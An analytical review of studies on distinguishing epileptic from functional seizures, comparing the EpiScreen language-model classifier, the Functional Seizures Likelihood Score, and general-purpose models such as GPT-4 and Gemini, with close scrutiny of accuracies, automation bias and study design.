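Some of the variation comes from who receives the help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model named the right disease first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with the model got the answer and none of the others did. A model helps most when it suggests a diagnosis the reader would not have considered. EpiScreen's neurologists could not gain in this way because they knew both possible answers in advance. The 52-study review also found that junior clinicians benefit more than senior ones, but the EpiScreen test had too few doctors to test this.

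In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians with a model's advice did better overall than those without it, but the gain depended heavily on the format of the advice. A standard answer raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, though neither increase was statistically significant. EpiScreen uses a different format, an answer with highlighted sentences, so its value has to be measured separately.

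*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* calls the evidence for realistic settings "limited and mixed". A stronger test of EpiScreen might use a similar design to this trial. The researchers recruited 97 participants from nine countries, most of them kidney specialists, randomly gave 53 of them AI help, and collected 556 case evaluations. The group without AI help never saw the AI's answers, so the effect of a second reading could not be mistaken for the effect of the help.

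### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems and discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists medical diagnosis among the tasks where researchers have found it, and attributes it partly to a preference for mental shortcuts and partly to people's belief that the machine's judgment is better than their own.

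The effect can be very large. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

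Doctors may defer to advice from people as much as to advice from AI. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI. Bad advice lowered accuracy by about the same amount whether or not participants were told this.

Other studies found much less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the percentage was above 25%. The advice led them to correct a mistake in 29, so it did slightly more harm than good on this measure. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth when the experts were under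 time pressure.

In the lung pathology trial, accuracy got worse with AI in only 32 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those the pathologist had adopted a wrong answer from the model. The number is low partly because the model was wrong in only 120 observations (2.3%). The 12 cases are a tenth of those. EpiScreen was wrong about 19% of its 300 patients, roughly eight times as often, so its users would have many more chances to be misled.

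The four neurologists clearly did not just copy EpiScreen. It misclassified 57 patients, while the residents misclassified 36 with its help and the seniors 32. The residents must therefore have been right about at least 21 of the patients EpiScreen misclassified, and the seniors about at least 25. How often EpiScreen led them to change a correct answer to a wrong one is unknown. The most informative figure would be their accuracy on those 57 patients with and without its help.

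Experiments with other systems give little support for Zhou and colleagues' hope that the highlighted sentences will keep doctors from accepting wrong answers. *AI Consilium* reports that when Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations, diagnostic accuracy fell, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis they were shown, even though the explanations contained important errors.

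Highlighting could have the same effect in EpiScreen. Very few signs occur in only one of the two conditions, so almost every note contains some sentences that fit the wrong diagnosis. If EpiScreen mistakes functional seizures for epilepsy, it may highlight an old stroke and a vague EEG abnormality, both real and relevant. A neurologist who sees these highlighted as reasons may find a diagnosis of epilepsy more convincing than if EpiScreen had given no reasons.

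## The Functional Seizures Likelihood Score, a simpler statistical tool

Zhou and colleagues compared EpiScreen with other methods, including the Functional Seizures Likelihood Score (FSLS), which uses 20 facts about a patient instead of a whole note. A doctor can enter them in an online calculator in under 30 seconds. Wesley Kerr, a neurologist now at the University of Pittsburgh, developed the score with colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). *Objective score from initial interview identifies patients with probable dissociative seizures* (Kerr, Janio and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as the Dissociative Seizures Likelihood Score. Kerr and colleagues wanted doctors to use it at a first neurology visit to find patients who should have video-EEG early.

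### From 76 facts to 20

Researchers have proposed more than 150 features that might distinguish epilepsy from functional seizures, mostly from small samples. Kerr's team studied 76 of them in 1,616 adults who entered UCLA's video-EEG unit between 2006 and 2019. These included details of the patient's history, such as head injuries, migraine, psychological trauma and current medications, and of the attacks, such as their length, their triggers and whether the eyes closed. The diagnoses met the ILAE's "documented" standard, so they are more certain than the hospital diagnoses used for EpiScreen.

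For the 1,126 patients admitted before May 2015, researchers took the facts from the earliest neurology note that described the patient's history. They built the score on 916 of these patients, 632 with epilepsy alone and 284 with functional seizures alone. For the 490 patients admitted later, trained interviewers asked the patient and any available caregivers a standard set of questions. The team reserved these later patients for testing.

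The score uses logistic regression, which multiplies the odds of functional seizures by a fixed factor for each fact:

odds = starting odds × factor for fact 1 × factor for fact 2 × …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient starts with odds of 1 to 6. If psychological trauma triples the odds, a concussion doubles them and long attacks multiply them by 1.5, the odds become 1/6 × 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. Kerr and colleagues published the real factors in a chart and built them into the online calculator. They also converted the factors into points, with one point for each additional medical illness, so that a doctor can add up a rough score without a computer.

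To shorten the list, a program started with all 76 facts and repeatedly removed those that contributed too little. The remaining 20 include the patient's sex, other illnesses, head injuries, psychological trauma and details of the attacks. Longer questionnaires are not necessarily better. *Phenotyping of review-of-systems responses to differentiate functional seizures from epilepsy* (Kerr, Allas and Sreenivasan, 2022) analyzed a general form on which patients mark any of 78 symptoms, and the best AUC was 0.74.

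### The comparison with neurologists

The score correctly classified 77% of the later patients who had either epilepsy or functional seizures. Of these 318 people, 241 had epilepsy, so always answering "epilepsy" would have been 76% accurate. But the score correctly identified 84% of the patients with functional seizures and 74% of those with epilepsy, a balanced accuracy of 79%.

Even so, only about half of the patients the score classified as having functional seizures had them. Kerr and colleagues put the share of functional seizures at 22% in their monitoring unit but 10% in an outpatient epilepsy center. With the same error rates, about one in four of the patients it classified this way in such a center would have functional seizures.

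The neurologists in the comparison were 84% accurate. They were epilepsy fellows, who have completed their neurology training and are specializing further. They judged patients on the day of admission or from admission notes, before anyone knew the video-EEG result. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the score's. The team suggested that the fellows might have drawn on earlier EEGs, scans or videos, which the score does not use.

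Both the fellows and the score assessed 95 of the patients. The numbers in the last column follow from the published percentages.

| Neurologist's answer | Score's answer | Patients | Had functional seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy | Epilepsy | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Functional | Epilepsy | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Epilepsy | Functional | 17 | 8 (47%) |
| Functional | Functional | 23 | 16 (70%) |

In this group of 95 patients, the fellows were right about 63 (66%) and the score about 74 (78%), which reverses the main result. The two results are hard to reconcile. An accuracy of 84% would mean the fellows were right about 105 of the 125 patients they assessed. If those 125 included the 95, the fellows would have needed 42 correct answers from the other 30 patients. The team may have converted the fellows' ratings into diagnoses differently in the two analyses. Either way, the study is poor evidence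 that either the fellows or the score was more accurate.

There is better evidence that they made different mistakes. They agreed on 58 of the 95 patients (61.1%). Two raters who gave each answer as often as these did would agree on 50.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is (61.1 − 50.7) / (100 − 50.7), or 21%, which is low.

One of the 29 patients with functional seizures (3%) was missed by both the neurologist and the score, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. A hospital that acted whenever either one suspected functional seizures would have caught the other 28, but it would also have flagged 32 of the 66 epilepsy patients. That might be acceptable if the next step is video-EEG, but not if it is stopping antiseizure drugs.

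Like EpiScreen, the score has no category for patients with both conditions. It classified 53% of them as having epilepsy and the rest as having functional seizures.

A later study at the University of Colorado found the score 81% accurate, and its data and code are public (Kerr, 2021, *Data & Code from Validation of a predictive calculator*). Carns, Israel and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised machine learning compared to large language models for identifying functional seizures*, measured an accuracy of 74% and an AUC of 0.85 on 114 written cases. A 2026 experiment with clinicians found 76% accuracy. The 2026 cases, and probably the 2025 ones, describe UCLA patients from the group already used to test the score in 2020, so only the Colorado figure comes from another hospital.

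### The experiment with clinicians

McFarlane, Allas and colleagues first reported the experiment in a 2024 conference abstract, *Quantifying the Impact of Computer-aided Diagnostic Score on the Diagnosis*. Participants read 117 cases in stages, starting with the history, then the score (in half of the cases), then the EEG and brain scan results. After each stage they chose the most likely diagnosis.

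Seizure specialists were right 68.2% of the time from the history alone, and other participants 51.7%. When they also saw the score, the non-specialists' accuracy rose to 56.7%, a gain of borderline statistical significance, while the specialists' accuracy was almost unchanged at 68.0%. Both groups would have done better by following the score, which was 78.6% accurate on its own, or by always answering "epilepsy", which was correct in 85 of the 117 cases (73%). Participants had a harder task than the neurologists in the EpiScreen study, since they could also answer that a patient had both conditions or a physical cause such as fainting.

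The full paper by Kerr and colleagues, published in January 2026, covered 163 readers and 1,142 readings. The readers included 17 epilepsy specialists and 51 non-clinicians. This time the team also used a statistical model to sort the readers into six groups by their performance with and without the score.

| Group | Accuracy from history alone | Accuracy with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 75% | 72% |
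| Near highest | 67% | 82% |
| Intermediate (first group) | 64% | 64% |
| Intermediate (second group) | 59% | 55% |
| Average | 41% | 60% |
| Poor | 28% | 27% |

Only the average and near-highest groups improved significantly. Their gains are slightly smaller elsewhere in the paper, at about 15 and 12 percentage points. These two groups contain 66% of the readers, so UPMC, the medical center where Kerr works, announced that the tool had improved accuracy for 66% of reviewers.

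That overstates the evidence, because the model used the readers' results with the score to form the groups and so could have put together people who improved by chance. The risk is considerable because half of the readers saw four cases or fewer. The 2024 comparison avoids this problem by grouping people by training, and the non-specialists in that comparison gained only five points.

The 2026 paper reports how often people follow good and bad advice, which EpiScreen's test did not show. In the average group, switching to a correct answer from the score raised accuracy by 21 points, and switching to a wrong one lowered it by 4. The near-highest group never switched to a wrong answer. Ignoring good advice was the bigger problem. When readers were wrong and the score was right, they changed their minds in only 30% to 45% of cases.

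The data do not support UPMC's explanation that experts failed to improve because the tool mostly repeated what they already knew. Kappa between the highest group and the score was only 32%, so the two disagreed fairly often. These readers could have learned something from the score but rarely changed their answers.

### The advantages and drawbacks of a fixed list

A doctor can see exactly how each fact affects the FSLS. If the record wrongly lists a concussion, the doctor can correct the entry and recalculate. Doctors can't check EpiScreen's sentence scores as easily. FSLS also needs no large language model, so any clinic with a web browser can use it.

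The score always gives the same result for the same 20 answers, whereas the language models that Carns and colleagues tested changed their diagnosis from one day to another for 33% of patients. This consistency is less of an advantage over EpiScreen, which compares two numbers inside the model rather than generating its answer partly at random.

However, the score depends on someone asking the questions, including one about sexual abuse. Reported rates of abuse differed between the older notes and the later interviews, and Kerr's team believes that many doctors had not asked or had not written down the answer. If a doctor skips such questions, the score loses some of its best information.

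A fixed list also leaves out whatever its designers could not measure. Other studies suggest that functional seizures often wax and wane, but the team could not test this properly with old records. In proposing another screening tool, Janocko (2021) criticized several earlier scores, including one of Kerr's, for not systematically examining all the features that research had already identified.

A list also loses the connections between facts. The Boston patient whose note Zhou and colleagues published often had a headache before her aura, the sensation that warns of an attack. If she treated the headache, no attack followed. A list can record the headache and the aura, but it needs a separate question to capture the effect of treatment. A model that reads the whole note can at least take that information into account.

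Kerr and colleagues feared that using sex and trauma in the score could worsen the treatment of women and stigmatize victims of abuse. They were reassured because readers did not become less accurate when they saw the score. But a tool can help on average and still misdiagnose more women who have both epilepsy and a history of abuse. The team would have to report error rates for those women separately to check for this. The same concern applies to EpiScreen, where the influence of sex and trauma is harder to see.

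### Why the score failed in EpiScreen's tests

Zhou and colleagues trained a new version of the score on each hospital's records rather than testing Kerr's published calculator. Their main text does not explain how they extracted the facts from the notes. Each version did better than guessing at its own hospital but not at the other. The Minnesota version had an AUC of 0.498 on Boston patients, and the Boston version had an AUC of 0.485 on Minnesota patients.

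The pattern of errors suggests a technical problem. The Minnesota version was 23.2% accurate in Boston, where 23.2% of patients had functional seizures, so it probably classified everyone as having functional seizures. That would be strange, because 79% of the patients it was trained on had epilepsy, and without useful information it should have predicted epilepsy. Perhaps some of the Boston data were missing or formatted differently, which pushed every patient across the cut-off.

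The Boston version's 573 false negatives and 360 false positives must all come from the Minnesota test set. If they were the errors among all 10,182 patients, the accuracy would be 91%, far above the reported 57%. The score therefore misclassified most of the test patients with functional seizures.

The AUC of 0.944 within Minnesota is also suspicious. The original score reached only 0.85 in the test by Carns and colleagues, even though it used facts from interviews, which should normally be more complete than facts extracted from hospital notes. As with EpiScreen, the cause could be easier patients or label leakage. For instance, if doctors in Minnesota asked about trauma mainly when they already suspected functional seizures, any recorded answer would be a clue to the diagnosis. A model that relied on this clue could fail in Boston if doctors there asked all their patients or none of them.

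The earlier studies show that a score of this kind can still work in a new setting. Kerr's team built the score from facts that people had found in notes, and it also worked with interviews at UCLA and then with patients in Colorado. EpiScreen's comparison is therefore not a fair test of the score as its designers intended it to be used. It is more relevant to automatic use, which Kerr's team is now pursuing. UPMC reports that the team wants software to flag possible functional seizures in patients' charts. Such software would also have to find the facts in whatever doctors had written.

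For a fairer comparison, trained readers could extract the 20 facts from a few hundred of EpiScreen's test notes and enter them into the published calculator. They should also count how many of the 20 each note contains, because a discharge summary may omit several.

The failure of the rebuilt score weakens Zhou and colleagues' argument that tools based on predefined facts handle overlapping symptoms poorly. The original score's AUC of 0.85, though measured on different patients, is within the range that EpiScreen's Minnesota-trained versions achieved in Boston. The failure does not affect EpiScreen's advertised AUC leads of 14.2% and 24.2% in cross-hospital tests, because those are leads over ClinicalBERT.

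## General-purpose AI models given patient accounts, case summaries and videos

FSLS requires someone to collect 20 facts, and EpiScreen's developers needed thousands of labeled notes. A doctor can instead give a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 a patient's own words, a case summary or a video and ask for a diagnosis. Researchers have tried all three and reported accuracies between 25% and 85%. These figures are hard to compare because the studies gave the models very different material and scored the answers differently.

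### How patients talk about their seizures

Researchers were diagnosing seizures from patients' words long before they had large language models. Pevy, Christensen and colleagues (2023) report in *Differentiating between epileptic and functional/dissociative seizures using semantic content analysis of transcripts* that experts given no clinical information except how patients spoke were right 80% to 90% of the time. The experts noted whether patients searched for words, which is typical of epilepsy, and whether they would talk about one particular seizure, such as the first or the worst. People with functional seizures more often resisted this and described their seizures in general.

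Pevy and colleagues tested whether a computer could pick up such differences by counting words. They used recorded consultations with 37 epilepsy patients and 21 functional-seizure patients, and kept only what the patient said before the doctor began to discuss the diagnosis. A program calculated what share of each patient's words fell into each of 21 categories. People with functional seizures used more words for negative emotions (a median of 1.7% of their words, against 1.0% for people with epilepsy) and more present-tense verbs (12.9% against 10.5%). The extra present-tense verbs fit these patients' habit of talking about their seizures in general.

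The team trained five kinds of statistical model on these percentages, repeatedly using 57 patients for training and the one left out for testing. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 81%, while always answering "epilepsy" would have scored 64%. The best model classified each patient by the diagnoses of the patients whose word use was most similar. Its 81% is probably somewhat optimistic, because it is the best of five results on a small group. Pevy and colleagues write that all five models recognized functional seizures better than epilepsy, but their percentages fit the group sizes only if the reverse is true. The best model was right about 31 of the 37 epilepsy patients (84%) and 16 of the 21 functional-seizure patients (76%).

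Doctors can learn to listen for these cues too. Opp, Kreul and colleagues, in *The EpiLing-Tool* (2025), gave 75 participants in one-day workshops a checklist with eight signs of epilepsy and eight of functional seizures, and played them recordings of 21 children and teenagers. The checklist gave the right diagnosis in 89% of ratings for epilepsy and 87% for functional seizures. However, all eight patients with functional seizures were girls and eight of the 13 with epilepsy were boys, so guessing from sex alone would have classified 16 of the 21 correctly.

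The interviewers in that study had to start with an open question and avoid mentioning any symptom before the patient did. If a doctor asks a series of specific questions instead, the patient has less chance to tell the story in their own way, and some of the cues may disappear.

### GPT-4 and the accounts of 41 patients

In *Can artificial intelligence diagnose seizures based on patients' descriptions?*, Ford, Pevy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the transcripts of 16 people with epilepsy and 25 with functional seizures. The patients had answered eight questions from a "digital doctor", a talking head on a computer screen. It asked, for example, what they were doing when their latest seizure started and how the seizure ended, but it asked no follow-up questions. Half of the transcripts had 399 words or fewer, whereas the typical patient in Pevy and colleagues' consultations said more than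 1,000.

The team used a version of GPT-4 from April 2024 and asked it for a diagnosis, a reason and a rating of its certainty. In zero-shot prompting, the model received only these instructions and the transcript, with no worked examples, or "shots". In one-shot prompting, the instructions also included one labeled transcript from each condition. Two-shot and three-shot prompting included two and three from each. Unlike fine-tuning, adding examples to the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters.

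Three neurologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, diagnosed the same patients from the same transcripts.

| Who made the diagnosis | Epilepsy patients correct | Functional-seizure patients correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 40% | 75% | 57% |
| GPT-4, one example of each | 58% | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-4, two examples of each | 60% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-4, three examples of each | 62% | 63% | 62% |
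| Neurologists (average) | 71% | 72% | 71% |

Without examples, GPT-4 was barely better than guessing. It was right 61% of the time, the same as a program that always answered "functional seizures", and it missed most of the epilepsy cases. Ford and colleagues also tried calling the condition "psychogenic nonepileptic seizures", telling the model to reason like an experienced neurologist, and changing its settings, but none of these changes helped noticeably. Ford and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had learned about seizures mainly from written accounts online, which differ from transcribed speech.

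One example of each condition raised balanced accuracy by seven points, mainly because the model recognized more epilepsy. More examples seemed to bring no further gain, but the tests were not equally hard. The team chose the examples from 18 patients whom all three neurologists had diagnosed correctly, and removed those used from the test. The three-shot test therefore had six fewer of the easiest cases, and the one-shot test only two fewer. With an adjustment for this based on GPT-4's zero-shot results, one, two and three examples of each condition all raised plain accuracy by roughly four to five points. That is about two more patients classified correctly, so chance could account for much of the gain.

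On the 18 easy cases, GPT-4 reached a balanced accuracy of 81% without any examples, while the neurologists scored 100% by definition. These transcripts were also about twice as long as the others, so Ford and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 would do better with fuller descriptions. That is plausible, but these were also the clearest cases, since they were selected because the neurologists got them right, and that could explain GPT-4's accuracy too. Running GPT-4 again on shortened versions of the long transcripts would show how much length matters.

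The other 23 transcripts were hard for both GPT-4 and the neurologists. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 diagnosed about 42% of them correctly and the neurologists about 49%, though the neurologists' figure is low partly because this group excludes the cases they all got right. Many of these accounts probably did not contain enough information for a diagnosis. Some of the reference diagnoses may also have been wrong, because patients recruited through charities reported their own diagnosis and many had probably never had video-EEG.

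Ford and colleagues also note that a model Pevy's team had trained on a slightly larger, overlapping set of recordings did noticeably better than GPT-4. For short spoken accounts, training on a few dozen patients seems to have helped more than a much larger model's general knowledge. EpiScreen's base models also improved with training, although they started from a higher level on hospital notes.

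### Case summaries and a lenient scoring rule

A case summary is easier to read than a transcript, because a clinician has already picked out the relevant facts. For *Supervised machine learning compared to large language models for identifying functional seizures* (2025), Kerr and colleagues wrote 114 summaries of patients who had epilepsy, functional seizures, both, or a physical condition that looked like a seizure. They gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT, running the older GPT-3.5, each patient's history first, then the EEG results, then the brain scans. GPT-4 was 85% accurate, compared with 74% for FSLS.

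That comparison depends on an unusual scoring rule, which Ge, Sun and Wang (2026) explain in their review, *Modern generative large language models in epilepsy care*. If a patient had only functional seizures and the model answered that the patient had both conditions, the answer counted as correct, on the reasoning that it still raised the possibility of functional seizures and could lead a doctor to refer the patient for more tests.

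If 20 patients have functional seizures alone and a model answers "both" for all of them, it scores 20 out of 20 under this rule and zero under a strict one. The rule is reasonable if the only question is which patients to send for video-EEG. It makes less sense for treatment, since a doctor who believes a patient has both conditions will usually continue the antiseizure drugs, which patients with functional seizures alone don't need. The rule also favors GPT-4 over FSLS, which cannot answer "both".

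Even with this advantage, GPT-4 had an AUC of 0.87, close to the 0.85 for FSLS, and the margins of error overlap widely. GPT-4 may therefore have been little better at ranking patients by how likely they were to have functional seizures. But the two methods often disagreed about individual patients. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 40%, so a doctor with one result would sometimes learn something from the other.

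Ge and colleagues reported that adding the EEG and scan results did not consistently improve the answers, although a neurologist would expect at least the EEG to help.

GPT-4 was much more accurate on these summaries than on Ford and colleagues' transcripts, but the use of summaries does not explain the whole difference. The patients were different, the summaries contained test results, and Ford and colleagues did not accept "both" as an answer.

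### Different answers on different days

When Kerr and colleagues gave the language models the same summary on different days, the diagnosis changed for 33% of the patients, or about 38 of the 114. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness.

Ford and colleagues set GPT-4's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its answers, so its diagnoses agreed closely over three runs without examples (kappa 0.85). The three neurologists agreed with one another much less (kappa 0.34) but were right more often. GPT-4's accuracy stayed at 61% when the researchers raised the temperature to 1.

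A doctor who asks a model only once would not notice that its answer can change, and the consequences for the patient depend on the change. A switch between "functional" and "both" might not affect a referral for video-EEG, but a switch between "functional" and "epilepsy" could decide whether the doctor prescribes drugs.

Asking the model about each patient several times would show whether its diagnosis changes, and a hospital could refer every patient for whom it does to a specialist. Taking the most common answer would also reduce random errors, but not mistakes that the model makes every time. The model's stated certainty is a poorer guide, since it was only moderately related to how much the answers varied in Kerr and colleagues' experiment.

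Answers can also change when a company replaces the model behind a product's name. Ge and colleagues point out that a hospital running a model on its own computers can keep the same version. They recommend that every study report the version, the date, the instructions and the number of repetitions.

### Videos from phones and hospital cameras

*Utility and limitations of homemade videos in differentiating functional seizures* (Gasparini, 2025) cites a study in which doctors' diagnostic accuracy rose from 78.6% to 95.2% when phone videos were added to the history and physical examination.

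*Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal LLMs in Differentiating Epileptic from Non-epileptic Events* (Patel, Vallamchetla and colleagues, 2026) tested four of Google's Gemini models on phone videos of attacks, without any patient history. The 24 videos came from 15 adults at one epilepsy center. Video-EEG had established that 19 of the attacks were epileptic and 5 were functional.

| Model | Correct (of 24) | Accuracy |
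|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 | 54.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 54.2% |
| Always "epileptic" | 19 | 79.2% |

All four models did worse than a program that always answered "epileptic". Gemini 2.0 Flash was right about only six videos, so it must have missed at least 13 of the 19 epileptic seizures, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake. The models typically rated their confidence at 8 or 9, but the ratings were unrelated to whether the answer was right.

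The two newest models did much better when the video showed mainly the face and upper body. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about 9 of these 10 videos but only 4 of the 14 that showed the whole body. This may be because close-ups make the eyes and mouth easier to see. But some patients contributed several videos, and the close-ups may have shown different kinds of attack. Cropping the whole-body videos and running the models on them again would better test whether the framing made the difference.

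Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Seizure Classification Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested a two-step method on 90 hospital videos of 29 patients, half showing epileptic seizures and half non-epileptic ones. First, freely available models, chiefly InternVL 3 for the pictures and Qwen-2 Audio for the sound, answered simple questions about each attack, such as whether the patient's head turned forcibly to one side. A small statistical model, trained on other patients' videos, then diagnosed each attack from the answers. It classified 68 of the 90 attacks correctly, with an AUC of 0.76.

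When specialists watched the videos and answered the questions themselves, the same kind of statistical model reached an AUC of 0.99, so the weak point was the AI models' recognition of the signs rather than the step that combined them into a diagnosis. On average across the signs, fewer than half of the AI models' reports that a sign was present were correct. One reason may be that the team cut each video into 30-second clips and counted most signs as present if the model reported them in any clip, which gave it more chances to make a false report in longer videos.

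*Seizure-Semiology-Suite* (2026) tested 11 freely available models and found that they had trouble identifying which side of the body was moving, when signs appeared and in what order. Further training on seizure videos substantially improved their results. A two-stage system reached an F1 score of 0.96 for telling epileptic from non-epileptic attacks, but like EpiScreen, it is a specialized system and not a general-purpose model used without further training. The F1 score combines the share of actual cases that a system finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.0.

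### The state of the evidence and the age of the models

Ge and colleagues searched for studies of generative language models in epilepsy care up to May 2026 and found 24. Only three, by Ford, Kerr and Patel, each with colleagues, are about distinguishing epileptic from functional seizures. The review excluded preprints, so it does not cover the EpiScreen preprint, and it did not formally grade the quality of the studies.

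*Can ChatGPT 4.0 Diagnose Epilepsy?* (Brigo, Broggi and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the worst results in the review, but it addresses a different question. It used the records of 597 patients who had come to an Italian emergency department with a first or second epileptic seizure. The study excluded non-epileptic attacks, so ChatGPT only had to decide whether a patient met the ILAE's definition of epilepsy, which does not count seizures caused by alcohol withdrawal, for instance. ChatGPT recognized 38 of the 216 patients with epilepsy (17.6%) and wrongly diagnosed it in 71 of the other 381 (18.6%). Its answers were no better than chance, but they don't show how well it can recognize functional seizures.

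In another study by Brigo's group, the same model made the opposite mistake when given 37 written cases. It identified at least 96.9% of the epilepsy cases but also diagnosed epilepsy in most of the patients who did not have it. A systematic review by Venkatesh, Prakash and colleagues, *Large Language Models in Epilepsy Care*, reports sensitivities from 17.6% to 96.9% and specificities from 26.7% to 81.4%. The two studies by Brigo's group appear to explain these wide ranges, since their figures match the ends of both.

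Ge and colleagues found the most consistent evidence for a narrower task, extracting specific facts from notes. In one study, freely available models reached an F1 score of 0.90 when listing patients' current antiseizure drugs from 280 clinic letters. Errors in such a list are easier to trace than errors in a diagnosis, because a doctor can check the list against the letter. Models might also extract the facts required for FSLS. The review concludes that doctors should not rely on general-purpose models for diagnosis or treatment without checking the answers themselves.

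The three studies of functional seizures used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which date from 2022 to 2024, and Gemini models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the review lists no test of a 2026 model on this diagnosis, so the scores don't measure what current models can do. Even within Patel and colleagues' small study, accuracy rose from 33% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 54% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

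The newest models in the review, including GPT-5, were tested only on other tasks. In one study, several models read the routine notes of 110 patients to find candidates for epilepsy surgery. By majority vote, they identified all 29 eligible patients, including 13 whom nobody had previously considered for surgery, and correctly ruled out 96% of the others. Finding surgery candidates also requires a model to interpret long, untidy notes, so newer models may do better on functional seizures too, but this needs to be tested directly.

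Repeating Ford and colleagues' experiment with a current model would be quick, since GPT-4 took about seven minutes to process all 41 transcripts. The team has not shared the transcripts, so other researchers cannot repeat the test on the same patients. But this also means the transcripts are unlikely to be in a newer model's training data, so they would allow a fairer test than published cases.

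## How the studies compare and what they mean for patients

No study has tested EpiScreen, the published FSLS calculator and a current general-purpose model on the same patients. Zhou and colleagues compared EpiScreen with a rebuilt version of FSLS and with general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025. Kerr and colleagues compared GPT-4 with FSLS in 2025. Any wider comparison must draw on studies that have little in common except the diagnosis.

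### The studies side by side

The EpiScreen accuracies in this table are for versions trained at the other hospital, because a new hospital would also use a version trained elsewhere. The share of epilepsy among the case summaries is an estimate from a later set of 117 cases, which probably describe many of the same patients.

| | EpiScreen | FSLS | GPT-4 on transcripts | GPT-4 on case summaries | Gemini on phone videos |
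|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Discharge summary, cut before the diagnosis | 20 facts about the patient | Patient's answers to eight questions | History, EEG and scan results | Video of one attack |
| Patients | 13,633, about 2,700 of them for testing | 916 to build the score, 318 to test it | 41 | 114 | 15 (24 videos) |
| Reference diagnosis | Hospital's discharge diagnosis | Video-EEG | Mixed, including patients' own reports | Video-EEG | Video-EEG |
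| Share with epilepsy | 77% in Boston, 79% in Minnesota | 76% | 39% | About 73% | 79% of videos |
| Test at a second hospital | Yes, in both directions | Yes, in Colorado | No | No | No |
| Test with doctors | Four neurologists used it on 300 cases | 163 readers, not all of them clinicians, used it on 117 cases | Three neurologists judged the same transcripts unaided | No | No |
| Accuracy | 70%–77% in Boston, 89%–92% in Minnesota | 77% at UCLA, 81% in Colorado | 61% without examples | 85% under a lenient scoring rule | 25%–54% |

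The bottom row should not be read as a ranking, because the place of the Qwen version of EpiScreen depends on which hospital's patients it is tested on. It was 74.0% accurate when trained in Minnesota and tested in Boston, below both FSLS at UCLA and GPT-4 on case summaries, but its accuracy rose to 91.8%, above both, when it was trained in Boston and tested in Minnesota.

The mix of diagnoses also distorts the comparison. FSLS at UCLA scored 16 points higher than GPT-4 did on transcripts, but each scored about what a program would get by always giving the more common diagnosis in its own group. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving both diagnoses equal weight. It was 79% for FSLS at UCLA, 83% for the Qwen version of EpiScreen on Minnesota patients, and 57% to 64% for GPT-4 in the study by Ford and colleagues. It doesn't correct for differences in difficulty, and even experienced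 neurologists reached only 71% on the transcripts in the Ford study.

The studies also used different reference diagnoses. The EpiScreen study compared the system's results with hospital doctors' diagnoses, and the text the system analyzed was written by the same doctors. The FSLS study compared its results with recordings of attacks, which is a stricter test.

Most of the studies are limited because they mainly used old records of people who had already reached a specialist hospital and left with a firm diagnosis. FSLS is a partial exception, because researchers interviewed its test patients. EpiScreen and FSLS can answer only "epilepsy" or "functional seizures", and few patients in any of the studies had both conditions or neither. Kerr and colleagues chose their 117 cases by working backward from the most recent admissions, so that the mix of patients would match that of a real monitoring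 unit. Four of these patients had both epilepsy and functional seizures, and two had a physical condition that only looked like a seizure, which is too few to show how well a tool or a doctor handles such cases.

A clinic that sees people after a first attack will see many more who have simply fainted. If 100 of its 1,000 patients had neither epilepsy nor functional seizures, a tool that can only choose between the two would be wrong about all 100, so its accuracy could be at most 90%.

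### The same model with a different mix of patients

The reliability of an answer depends on both the model and how common each condition is in the clinic. The Boston-trained Qwen version of EpiScreen illustrates this, because Zhou and colleagues published error counts for it at both hospitals. In the Minnesota test group, it misclassified 145 of 434 patients with functional seizures as having epilepsy. Its accuracy implies that it also misclassified about 22 of 1,602 patients with epilepsy, giving a sensitivity of 98.6% and a specificity of 66.6%. In the Boston test group, it misclassified 49 of 530 patients with epilepsy and, based on its accuracy, about 65 of 160 with functional seizures, giving a sensitivity of 90.8% and a specificity of 59.4%.

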